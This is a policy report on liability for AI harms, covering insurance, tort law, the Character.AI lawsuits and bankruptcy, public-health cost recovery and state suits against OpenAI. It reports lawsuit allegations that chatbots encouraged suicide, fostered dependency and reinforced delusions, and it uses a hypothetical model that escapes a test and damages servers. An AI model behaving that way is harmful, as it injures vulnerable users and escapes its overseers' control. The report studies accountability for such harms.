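Some of the problems in cyber insurance arise because criminals cause the losses deliberately. *The Dark Side of Insurance*, by Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat (2023), points out that insurers' ransom payments help to finance further attacks. When one company improves its defences, attackers may simply move to another. They also change their methods when a defence becomes common, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. These problems don't arise when the harm is accidental, as when a hospital's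 AI system ranks patients wrongly.

Schwarcz and Wolff grant part of this. They expect insurers to handle crashes of self-driving cars fairly well, because the crashes are visible and may become frequent enough to provide useful statistics. They are more doubtful about chatbots and AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), because the technology changes so fast that past accidents may be a poor guide to future ones, even when no attacker is involved. Some AI harms do involve an attacker, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that a criminal used AI to write the malicious software, in which case the insurer cannot record the loss as AI-related.

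The shortage of data carries over to AI almost unchanged, since companies have as much reason to hide an AI failure as a break-in. So does the difficulty of inspection, although one figure that Schwarcz and Wolff cite suggests otherwise. In a 2025 IBM study, 13 percent of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those lacked proper controls on who could use their AI systems. Schwarcz and Wolff take this as a sign of how hard AI is to secure, but it could equally mean that many companies have skipped an obvious precaution that insurers could already require. To know whether requiring it would help, insurers would also need to know how many of the companies without a breach lacked the same controls.

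AI losses are also spread over more kinds of policy than cyber losses, which mostly fall under their own policies. Schwarcz and Wolff expect this to give insurers fewer chances to build expertise, but Abraham thinks separate AI policies will grow as cyber policies did. Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that the market will meet the need for cover, noting that cyber insurance is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. This is consistent with Abraham's scepticism about safety, because insurers can sell a lot of cover without preventing much harm.

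The comparison with cyber insurance is weakest for the disasters Trout cares about most. Woods and Moore observe that a company usually gains more from its own security than its insurer does, because insurance covers only part of what a break-in costs. A sensible company would therefore already have bought any defence worth the money, leaving its insurer little to improve. An escaped AI model would mostly harm strangers, so an insurer that had to pay for the damage would have more room to improve the developer's precautions, and it could afford to send engineers to the few developers involved.

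Most deployers look far more like cyber insurers' customers. They suffer part of the loss themselves, they buy fairly small policies through brokers, and an insurer would have to inspect thousands of them. A hospital group that asks for a $20 million policy will probably get a form with a question about whether it tests its AI systems.

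## The case that courts can make AI developers pay

An insurer has reason to inspect an AI developer only if a court could make that developer pay for the harm its systems do. Some legal scholars think the threat of lawsuits could by itself provide most of the incentive for safety. A developer that expects to pay for every injury will try to prevent injuries whether or not it is insured, and it knows its own models better than any underwriter or regulator does.

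Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem", which is that developers put other people at risk without bearing the cost. Weil was answering three writers who saw tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, as a "gap-filler" until regulators wrote proper rules.

### What a victim has to prove

Under *negligence*, the usual rule in American injury cases, victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Some judges decide what care was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. If a developer chose not to spend $2 million to remove a 1 percent chance of $500 million in harm, which is an expected loss of $5 million, a court using this test should find it negligent. But the victim's lawyers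 have to identify the precaution, and they seldom know what the developer could have done differently when it trained the model. A developer that took every reasonable precaution owes nothing for the harm that remains.

Under *product liability*, a victim can win by showing that what the company sold had a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning. For an unsafe design, many American courts expect the victim to describe a reasonable alternative, which brings back much of the difficulty of proving negligence. It is also unclear whether a chatbot is a product. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, cite a standard summary of American law that applies these rules to "tangible personal property".

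Under *strict liability*, the developer pays for harm no matter how careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. American courts already apply strict liability to such "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks even when people are careful. Using a chatbot is common, so the comparison works better for building frontier models, which only a few companies do.

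Strict liability gives a developer a reason to look for precautions that nobody outside the company has thought of, and to delay a model when no precaution works. Negligence cases rarely examine whether a developer should have delayed a model. But American courts do not generally apply strict liability to AI. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two main weaknesses in current law: the need to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter.

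### Where the law stands in December 2026

The best-known test of these rules began in 2024, when Megan Garcia of Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution.

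The ruling encouraged other families, but it came from one trial judge before either side had presented its evidence. In early 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

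OpenAI faces similar claims. According to EconoFact, the parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose case opened this report, allege that the company built ChatGPT "with features intentionally designed to foster psychological dependency". AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) reports that seven more families sued frontier developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis or encouraged suicide. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The estate alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusions about her.

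States have also sued AI developers. Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI draws on company records showing more than 21.6 million American accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A state can sue without waiting for an injured family to find a lawyer, and its investigators can demand documents before a case begins.

Lawsuits may already have changed the design of Character.AI's app. CNN reports that after families sued, the company added pop-ups directing users to mental health services and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. No court had ordered either change. This is some of the most direct evidence that litigation can make an AI developer more careful, although senators were also investigating the company, and the ban came a year after Garcia sued.

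Juries can order companies to pay large sums when a case reaches them. In the Tesla Autopilot case, a Florida jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third of that, about $43 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and the new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after that date. An injured person must still show that the product was defective, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the injury, when technical complexity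 makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a person who lost savings by following a chatbot's advice would need another legal route. A business also can't use it to recover its own losses from a faulty AI system.

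American legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. The RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would protect developers when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses their system, if the developers publish certain information about it. In Illinois, SB 3444 as introduced in 2026 would protect frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill. Under such a law, a developer that was careless but not reckless could owe nothing for the kind of disaster that Trout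 thinks developers already neglect.

### How contracts send the loss back

OpenAI and Anthropic both used standard terms in 2025 that left most losses with the customer.

| Standard terms in 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Most the developer owes a business customer | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Most the developer owes a consumer | Fees paid in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater | Fees paid in the previous 6 months or $100, whichever is greater |
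| Promise that the output is accurate | None | None |
| Claims the developer will defend for a business customer | Mainly intellectual property claims | Mainly intellectual property claims |
| Claims the business customer must defend for the developer | Include claims over the customer's content and prohibited uses | Include claims over the customer's inputs and prohibited uses |

In the invented hospital case, the victims won $45 million from the hospital group. If the group had bought the model directly from the developer on these terms for $300,000 a year, it could recover at most that amount, or less than one cent for each dollar it owed. A large hospital chain might negotiate a better contract. But many hospitals buy from a smaller company that builds its product on a developer's model, and that company may be unable to pay a large claim or pass it on to the developer.

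Both developers agreed to defend customers against copyright claims, which worry almost every business customer. Hospitals, a small part of the market, worry about patients being ranked wrongly.

Suzanne Adams's estate never agreed to these caps, so they should not limit its claim over what ChatGPT told her son. American courts often refuse to enforce a cap when a company was grossly negligent, and the European directive bars companies from using a contract to escape liability to an injured person. But a developer that loses to a victim may be able to recover the money from a deployer that promised to cover such claims.

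### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Investors valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). By October 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*). On 12 October it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which an American company keeps operating while a court supervises the payment of its debts. It listed assets of $50 million to $100 million.

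Lawsuits were only part of the cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy filing. The company told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it without enough cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its banker also blamed the litigation and the regulators for its failed search for a buyer, which produced one unusable offer from 28 candidates, according to Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026).

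The auction in December did better. Smirks and Pangs, a new company owned by a New York venture fund, won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of that is cash, a figure also reported in The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's technology and for certain legal claims it owned. The court planned to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

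The two sales would raise $44.7 million in cash, but much less may be left for creditors. Disney had paid $7.5 million by mid-October. If that was an advance on its price, the sales would bring in another $37.2 million. If the company kept losing money at the same rate until the planned closing date of 31 December, it would use up another $21 million to $23 million, not counting the fees of the lawyers and bankers who handled the bankruptcy.

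Injured families are among the last to be paid from what remains of a bankrupt company. Lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid first, then the costs of the bankruptcy itself, then certain wages and taxes. Families who are still suing share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors, ahead of only the shareholders. A family that settled but had not received its money would generally be in the same group. For illustration, if $15 million reached this group and its claims totaled $150 million, a family with a $5 million claim would receive $500,000. Any liability insurance the company had bought could add to this.

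The families cannot pursue their existing claims against the app's new owner. The company asked the court to let it sell its assets free of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November also required the court to find that the buyer was not liable for "any user interactions" before the sale, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Families may benefit from this, since a buyer that had to take on the old lawsuits would have offered less or stayed away. The new owner could still face claims over injuries after the sale.

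For deterrence, the timing matters more than the amount. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, left for Google in 2024 with dozens of colleagues, in a deal worth $2.7 billion to the company, much of which reportedly went to its investors. Garcia sued weeks later. By the time the company ran out of money, many of the people who had built the app and profited from it had already left, so its bankruptcy cost them little. Garcia had also sued the founders personally, which is one way to reach people who have left, but she had to show that they were themselves at fault.

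State attorneys general used the bankruptcy to ask for safety measures. They told the court in October that any sale had to address child safety and privacy, and 42 of them later objected to the sale of users' chats. The final deal leaves out the accounts of users under 18. The creditors, including injured families, had a different interest from the states because they would receive more if the company sold more of its data. Rijo found nothing in the November contract that commits the buyer to any safety or privacy rules after the sale.

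Google could contribute far more to families' compensation than the auction. A bankruptcy stops lawsuits against the bankrupt company, but usually not against its co-defendants. Conway's 2025 ruling allowed Garcia to argue that Google supplied a component of the app and knowingly assisted its makers. Google joined the settlements in early 2026, so families with unsettled claims still have no ruling that Google was responsible.

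They would also need to bring their case in a favourable state. If a jury awarded $10 million and found Google 20 percent responsible, some states could make Google pay the full amount because Character.AI could not. In Florida, where Garcia sued, Google would owe only $2 million in most negligence cases.

### Charging for a disaster before it happens

A large enough disaster would leave even the richest developer unable to pay the damages. In an essay for Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. American agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the deaths alone would amount to over $10 trillion in harm.

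Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

In a hypothetical example, a developer releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $1 billion. The developer has only $100 billion in assets and insurance, so its expected bill is $10 million. The remaining $990 million of expected harm does not affect its decisions.

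The same weakness also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident, in which the model escapes from a test and does $20 million of damage to another company's servers before engineers shut it down. An ordinary court award would be $20 million. To make the developer take account of the missing $990 million, the court would add punitive damages of $9.9 billion, because a 1 in 10 chance of paying $9.9 billion costs the developer $990 million on average. The developer would then have a financial reason to fix the weakness before any accident happened.

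American law leaves little room for such an award. Most states reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. At nine times, the award in the example would be $180 million. That would add $18 million to the developer's expected costs, far less than the $990 million the proposal calls for. Weil accepts that these ideas are "much more controversial" than his description of current law, but says most objections come from people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that the reforms could pass.

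The sums also depend on a probability that nobody can measure well. The right award would be $99 billion if the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, but $990 million if it were 1 in 100,000. A jury that heard a different expert defend each number would have little basis for choosing between them. Regulators deciding whether to permit the model would need a similar estimate but, unlike a jury, could reconsider it as evidence came in.

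A developer might also respond by preventing only the small accidents. Suppose a $50 million filter would halve them and leave the chance of disaster unchanged. If courts went on awarding $9.9 billion for each accident, the filter would save the developer about $495 million in expected punitive damages. It would also remove some of the warnings that might have led somebody to fix the underlying weakness. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes basing the award on how much preventing that kind of accident would also reduce the risk of disaster. Courts would then award large punitive damages for the escaped model and none for a chatbot's bad refund advice. They would need to know a good deal about AI to make that distinction in harder cases.

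Character.AI could not have paid even a small fraction of a $9.9 billion award. By February 2026 Weil was combining punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026). Adding insurance makes the proposal more workable for small developers, but courts would no longer be the only ones disciplining them. An insurer would have to agree to cover punitive damages, and some states do not allow that coverage. If a disaster came without a smaller accident first, courts would have had no earlier case in which to make the developer pay for the risk.

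### Harms that seldom lead to a judgment

Victims may struggle to connect an injury to any human decision. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. The user gave a harmless instruction, and the developer can argue that it sold a general-purpose tool.

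Mukherjee and Chang think courts can solve much of this by examining how the system worked. Its goals, safeguards and ability to predict consequences would be evidence of the choices people made when they built and used it. California has dealt with part of the problem more simply. Since January 2026, a defendant there cannot avoid liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, although victims must still prove the rest of their case.

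If a faulty AI system overcharges five million people by $20 each, they lose $100 million in total, but none of them would hire a lawyer over $20. They can combine their claims in a class action, which makes the case worth a lawyer's time, but many companies try to prevent this in their terms of service. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms, for example, required most American users to resolve disputes through individual arbitration, a private alternative to court, unless they had opted out. A state attorney general isn't bound by a customer's agreement to arbitrate and can sue on behalf of the public. Governments may also sue for their own losses, such as the cost of treating injured people.

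When a criminal uses an AI system, the criminal is the obvious person to blame but can rarely pay. If the victim sues the developer instead, the developer will argue that the crime was somebody else's choice. American courts often accept that argument unless the crime was foreseeable, and developers' own safety tests can help a victim show that it was. A company that has publicly reported that its model can help people break into computer networks will find it hard to claim that such use surprised it. The same rule could discourage developers from running such tests or writing down the results, much as lawyers discouraged written reports after data breaches. Strict liability would weaken that incentive if it covered criminal misuse, because a developer could be liable even if it had no record of the danger.

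## The case that public health systems will pay and can recover the money

People injured by AI may need hospital care, psychiatric treatment or a disability pension even if they never sue the developer, and in most rich countries the public pays for much of this. Governments therefore bear some of the cost of injuries that never reach a court or insurer. They also have powers that victims lack, because they buy a great deal of medical software, decide which medical products may be sold, and can sue to recover what they have spent.

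### How an injury becomes a public bill

In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. Three months later he arrived at hospital with bromide poisoning, paranoid and hallucinating, and he stayed for three weeks. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) would have paid for all of his care. The doctors never saw ChatGPT's responses to him, so a health system trying to recover the money from OpenAI would have had little evidence.

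Mental health care can cost more, because it may last for years. In October 2026 several American states accused OpenAI of selling a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). If the states are right, some of the chatbot's users will have been treated in emergency departments and psychiatric wards. Those who cannot return to work may claim disability benefits, which usually come from a different budget than the hospital's.

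A public hospital can also cause the injury itself by relying on a faulty AI tool. It then pays compensation as well as the cost of further treatment.

Nobody appears to have published a figure for any of these costs. NHS Resolution's *Annual report and accounts 2024/25* puts compensation for avoidable incidents in England at almost £5 billion a year, but that covers every cause. When someone asked under freedom-of-information law how many claims involved AI or other technology, NHS Resolution filed the request under equipment malfunction, lack of facilities and problems with medical records, according to its published log. This suggests that it has no separate category for AI. Treatment costs are even harder to find, because hospital records show a poisoning or a psychosis but usually not the AI advice that came before it.

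### England and the United States

The NHS runs most of England's hospitals and treats almost everyone. Its hospitals pay into a common fund, managed by NHS Resolution, that compensates patients injured by negligence. In the invented hospital case, the NHS would pay the $25 million for extra treatment and the $45 million that victims won, and would recover $2 million from the developer, leaving it to bear $68 million of the $100 million in harm. If $5 million of testing would have prevented the failure, the NHS could have paid for the testing and saved a net $63 million.

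That gives the NHS more reason to care than any other institution in the example, though the people who choose the software may not feel that incentive. A hospital's contribution to the fund depends only partly on its own claims. Another hospital may treat the injured patients, and the welfare department pays their disability benefits.

In the United States, the $25 million would fall on Medicare (for people over 65 and some disabled people), Medicaid (for people with low incomes), and private insurers. None of them runs the hospital that made the mistake. Americans also change insurers often, so a private insurer that prevents a 60-year-old's long illness may mostly be saving money for Medicare. The closest American equivalent to the NHS is the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals. The federal government pays the negligence claims against those hospitals.

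Public payers in England and the United States can recover money when a victim's claim succeeds. If a developer compensates an injured person in England, the government can also charge the developer for that person's hospital care, up to a cap, and for some benefits. In the United States, Medicare and Medicaid can recover what they spent on a patient from the patient's settlement. Many victims never claim, and in those cases public payers recover nothing this way.

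### What NHS Resolution has told hospitals about AI

A private insurer can exclude AI from its policies, but NHS Resolution has told hospitals that its cover extends to all NHS clinical care, including care that uses AI. The cover applies even when staff use a tool their hospital has not approved, as long as they are treating NHS patients as part of their job. NHS Resolution warns that harm from some AI devices may take several years to become apparent, and that product liability law may not help with delayed harm.

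Hospitals cannot easily shift the blame to the software. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, published a statement on how existing law applies to AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that an NHS hospital using AI has a "non-delegable" duty of care, so it remains responsible for a patient even if it hands part of the work to someone else. Doctors also still face the usual test of negligence, which is whether a responsible group of fellow professionals would have accepted what they did.

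In its guidance on AI tools that write up consultations, NHS England similarly warned general practitioners that they "may still be liable" for negligence claims, Pulse Today's *GP liability warning as health secretary pushes use of AI in NHS* reports. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against such claims, thinks this leaves the NHS and its staff "unfairly exposed". It argues that British law does not clearly treat AI systems as products, so doctors may bear all the legal responsibility for a defective one, according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*. The society would save money if developers paid more of these claims, but its account of the law fits NHS Resolution's advice.

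Unlike a private insurer, NHS Resolution cannot refuse to cover a risk, so prevention is one of its few ways to save money. It has already tried this in maternity care, where it collects an extra 10 percent from hospitals and returns the money to those that meet ten safety standards. Its guidance on AI does not include a similar reward.

### Refusing to buy

NHS Resolution says hospitals should secure a way to recover their losses and make the manufacturer carry enough insurance. It also recommends recording which version of a tool was in use and watching for "drift", a gradual change in how well a model performs. One national standard requires the maker of health software to assess its dangers, and another requires the hospital to assess them again before using it.

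A small medical software company that wants to sell to the NHS can hardly ignore these conditions, but enforcement is weaker than the rules. In June 2025 NHS England warned that hospitals and general practitioners were widely using AI note-taking tools that did not meet its standards.

The conditions affect general-purpose developers only through the companies that build on their models. If the NHS refused to buy any note-taking tool that inserted a false statement into more than one note in 1,000, companies selling such tools would test several models and choose one that met that standard. The developer of a more accurate model would then win business. But other customers already reward accuracy, and a note-taking company has no reason to test whether the model could escape from its developer's servers or help somebody build a weapon.

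Purchasing conditions do nothing about the man who ate sodium bromide, because no hospital bought the chatbot he used.

### Refusing approval

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency in Britain and the Food and Drug Administration in the United States regulate software that counts as a medical device. Either can keep a dangerous device off the market, which is a stronger power than any insurer has.

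Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A company that sells software for detecting strokes on brain scans needs clearance. A general chatbot usually doesn't need it if its developer never offered it for diagnosis, even if the chatbot tells a user that his numb arm is probably nothing to worry about. When OpenAI launched a health version of ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

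Other regulators can stop a general-purpose developer when they have a law to enforce. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. The authority acted without waiting for proof of injury, though its concern was mainly privacy rather than health.

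### Suing for the cost of treatment

American smokers began suing cigarette companies in the 1950s and almost always lost, partly because juries thought they had chosen to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi sued the companies for the cost of treating smokers under Medicaid, arguing that the taxpayers who had paid for it had never chosen to smoke. Other states followed. Four states settled separately, and in November 1998 the other 46 reached a joint settlement with the largest companies.

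| Suits over | Main wave of government suits began | Main settlement | Promised payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco in the United States | 1994 | 1998 | $206 billion over the first 25 years |
| Opioids in the United States | 2014 | 2021–2022 | Up to $26 billion from four companies, over as long as 18 years |
| Tobacco in Canada | 2001 | 2025 | About C$24.7 billion for provinces and territories |
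| Social media in the United States (Meta) | 2023 | August 2026 (proposed) | $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion over ten years |

The tobacco companies gave up billboards, cartoon characters and most sponsorship. They closed their lobbying institute and released millions of internal documents. They also raised the price of cigarettes by 45 cents a pack, so smokers paid much of the cost. The share of American 17- and 18-year-olds who smoked fell from about 37 percent in 1997 to about 24 percent in 2003, and higher prices were probably one reason. But the companies' yearly payments to the states rise and fall with cigarette sales, which gave the states a financial interest in people continuing to smoke. Most states also spent most of the money on things other than reducing smoking.

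Courts never thoroughly tested the legal argument. The federal government sued tobacco companies in 1999 to recover what Medicare and other programmes had spent, and a judge dismissed those claims the next year.

American cities, counties and states sued the companies that made and distributed addictive opioid painkillers. Three distributors and Johnson & Johnson agreed to a $26 billion settlement, and deals with other companies brought the total above $50 billion. At least 85 percent of the $26 billion must go toward dealing with the epidemic, for example by treating addiction. Johnson & Johnson agreed to stop selling opioids, and the distributors agreed to share data through an independent body that looks for suspicious orders. These changes came late, as doctors had been prescribing fewer opioids since 2012 and illegal fentanyl caused most opioid deaths by 2021.

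British Columbia passed a law to make it easier to recover health care costs from tobacco companies. It lets the province sue the companies directly and use statistics to prove how much disease smoking caused across the population, without identifying individual patients. A court struck down the first version in 2000. The province passed another, sued in 2001 and won at Canada's Supreme Court in 2005, and the other provinces copied the law. The companies sought protection from their creditors in 2019, and in 2025 a judge approved a C$32.5 billion settlement, about three-quarters of it for the provinces and territories. Health charities complained that the deal did little to reduce smoking.

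In 2018 British Columbia passed a similar law for opioids. In 2024 it introduced a bill that would have covered many other harmful products, including social media, but shelved it after several social media companies agreed to talks.

### Social media companies in 2026

American attorneys general began investigating social media companies in 2021, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026). Dozens of states sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in 2023. They said the company had designed features to keep children using its apps and had misled the public about the danger. Meta settled in August 2026, in the second week of a trial in California.

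The proposed settlement with Meta would limit under-18s to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit, and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. It would also bring in an independent auditor who could take concerns to the states, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). California's share is earmarked for preventing or treating mental health problems and other harms to young people. Meta took in about $200 billion in 2025, so even the highest payment would average less than 1 percent of that each year, and the changes to its apps may well cost it more.

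If TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms, Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion rather than $12.2 billion and the daily limit will fall to one hour, according to the Minnesota Attorney General (2026). A settlement written this way could ease the competitive pressure that worries Trout, because no company would have to accept the tougher terms before its rivals do.

New Mexico took Meta to trial on its own. In March a jury set a penalty of $375 million, and in August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people, NPR reports. Meta disagrees with the verdict. The judge also ordered warnings on the apps, a monthly time limit for under-18s and restrictions on Meta's AI chatbots, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Meta builds its own AI models, so a state has already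 used a lawsuit over social media to restrict an AI developer's product.

About 1,200 school districts have brought similar suits. Breathitt County, a small rural district in Kentucky, was the first to come close to trial and sought more than $60 million for a 15-year mental health programme, according to The Next Web's *Meta settles bellwether Kentucky case, ending first school-district trial*. It settled in May for about $27 million, of which Meta paid $9 million, according to Miami Herald's *Social media companies pay $27 million to settle Kentucky school district's lawsuit*. As of May, the next trial, brought by a district in Tucson, Arizona, was due in January 2027, according to Daily Journal's *Meta reaches settlement before first federal social media addiction bellwether trial*.

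### Governments against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Kentucky had already sued Character.AI. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seven of them with Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for young users and wanted policies that applied to every AI company.

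These eight suits rest on consumer protection laws, which mainly lead to fines and orders to stop deceiving people. California sued in November and went further by calling OpenAI a "public nuisance", meaning a danger to the public's health or safety. A court that agrees can order the company to end the danger and pay for dealing with it. Governments used the same argument against opioid companies, with mixed results. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson in 2019, but the state's highest court overturned the award two years later.

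British Columbia sued OpenAI in September over a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge that killed eight people and wounded 27. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account, but she opened another. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers wanted to tell the police about her and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested these claims.

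The public cost is unusually easy to see in this case because the Canadian and provincial governments are to spend $200 million on a new school and health centre for the town, according to CKOM. British Columbia says it would put any money it wins toward the community and the school. The Government of British Columbia (2026) compares the case to its actions against tobacco, opioid and vaping companies, but this is an ordinary negligence suit in an American court, without a cost-recovery law to help it. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, Lee (2026) calls the legal theory new and the obstacles real. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims from victims and families, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia, and it could make the same argument about the province's claim.

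So governments have sued AI developers, but none appears to have recovered the cost of treating anyone.

### Whether governments would act too late

These powers work best against companies that sell medical AI, because those companies need hospitals' business and often a regulator's approval, while developers of general-purpose AI need neither. A government can still sue those developers, but usually only after many people have been hurt, and a payment ten years later cannot undo the harm.

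A public health system would also have to prove how much of the harm AI had caused. Suppose that 10,000 people in a province need psychiatric hospital care each year, at $20,000 each, for a total of $200 million. Half the population uses chatbots, and users are 20 percent more likely than non-users to need this care. If chatbots cause the whole difference, they account for about 9 percent of the cases, or $18 million a year. If users are only 2 percent more likely to need care, the figure is $2 million. People who are already unwell may also turn to chatbots more often, in which case the true figure could be zero. The harm from tobacco was much easier to prove, because smokers get lung cancer at least 15 times as often as people who have never smoked.

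The best reply is that governments are moving much faster than before. Mississippi sued 30 years after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, and the states sued Meta 19 years after Facebook began. Florida sued OpenAI three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's complaint against OpenAI also concerns models that could endanger the public, so the case doesn't depend entirely on past harm. An order that limits a product or installs an auditor also protects people who have not yet been hurt.

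The prospect of a suit could also change what a developer does today. A one-in-ten chance of paying $17 billion in ten years, discounted at 10 percent a year, is equivalent to losing about $650 million now. That would justify a lot of safety testing, if the people in charge care about a bill that may arrive after they have left. This argument is persuasive for harms that build up gradually across millions of users, as with social media. It is much weaker for a sudden disaster, because governments would have no time to sue before the damage was done.

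If investors knew about the distant bill, they could make managers take it seriously. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and it has 69,800 words on risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that this discussion covers what AI could cost the company's shareholders but leaves out what its products could cost everyone else. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document on those costs, partly because shareholders may have to pay them eventually.

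## The case that pension funds can demand safety as shareholders

An investor who owns only Anthropic shares can ignore the harm Anthropic's models do to everyone else, unless a court orders the company to pay damages. A large pension fund owns small stakes in several thousand companies, so if one of them makes money by harming the others, the fund may lose more than it gains. An investor like this is called a *universal owner*. The business scholars James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the theory in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), and campaigners have mostly used it to argue that pension funds should press oil companies to cut emissions.

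### When a shortcut costs the fund money

In an invented example, an AI developer skips several months of security testing and earns an extra $10 billion by releasing its model early. Criminals then steal the model and use it to attack banks, shops and airlines, which lose $15 billion. A fund that owns 1 percent of each of these companies gains $100 million from the developer and loses $150 million on the others.

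| Investor | Gain from the developer | Loss on other companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with 10 percent of the developer and no other shares | $1 billion | $0 | Gains $1 billion |
| Fund with 1 percent of every company | $100 million | $150 million | Loses $50 million |
| Fund with 2 percent of the developer and 1 percent of the others | $200 million | $150 million | Gains $50 million |

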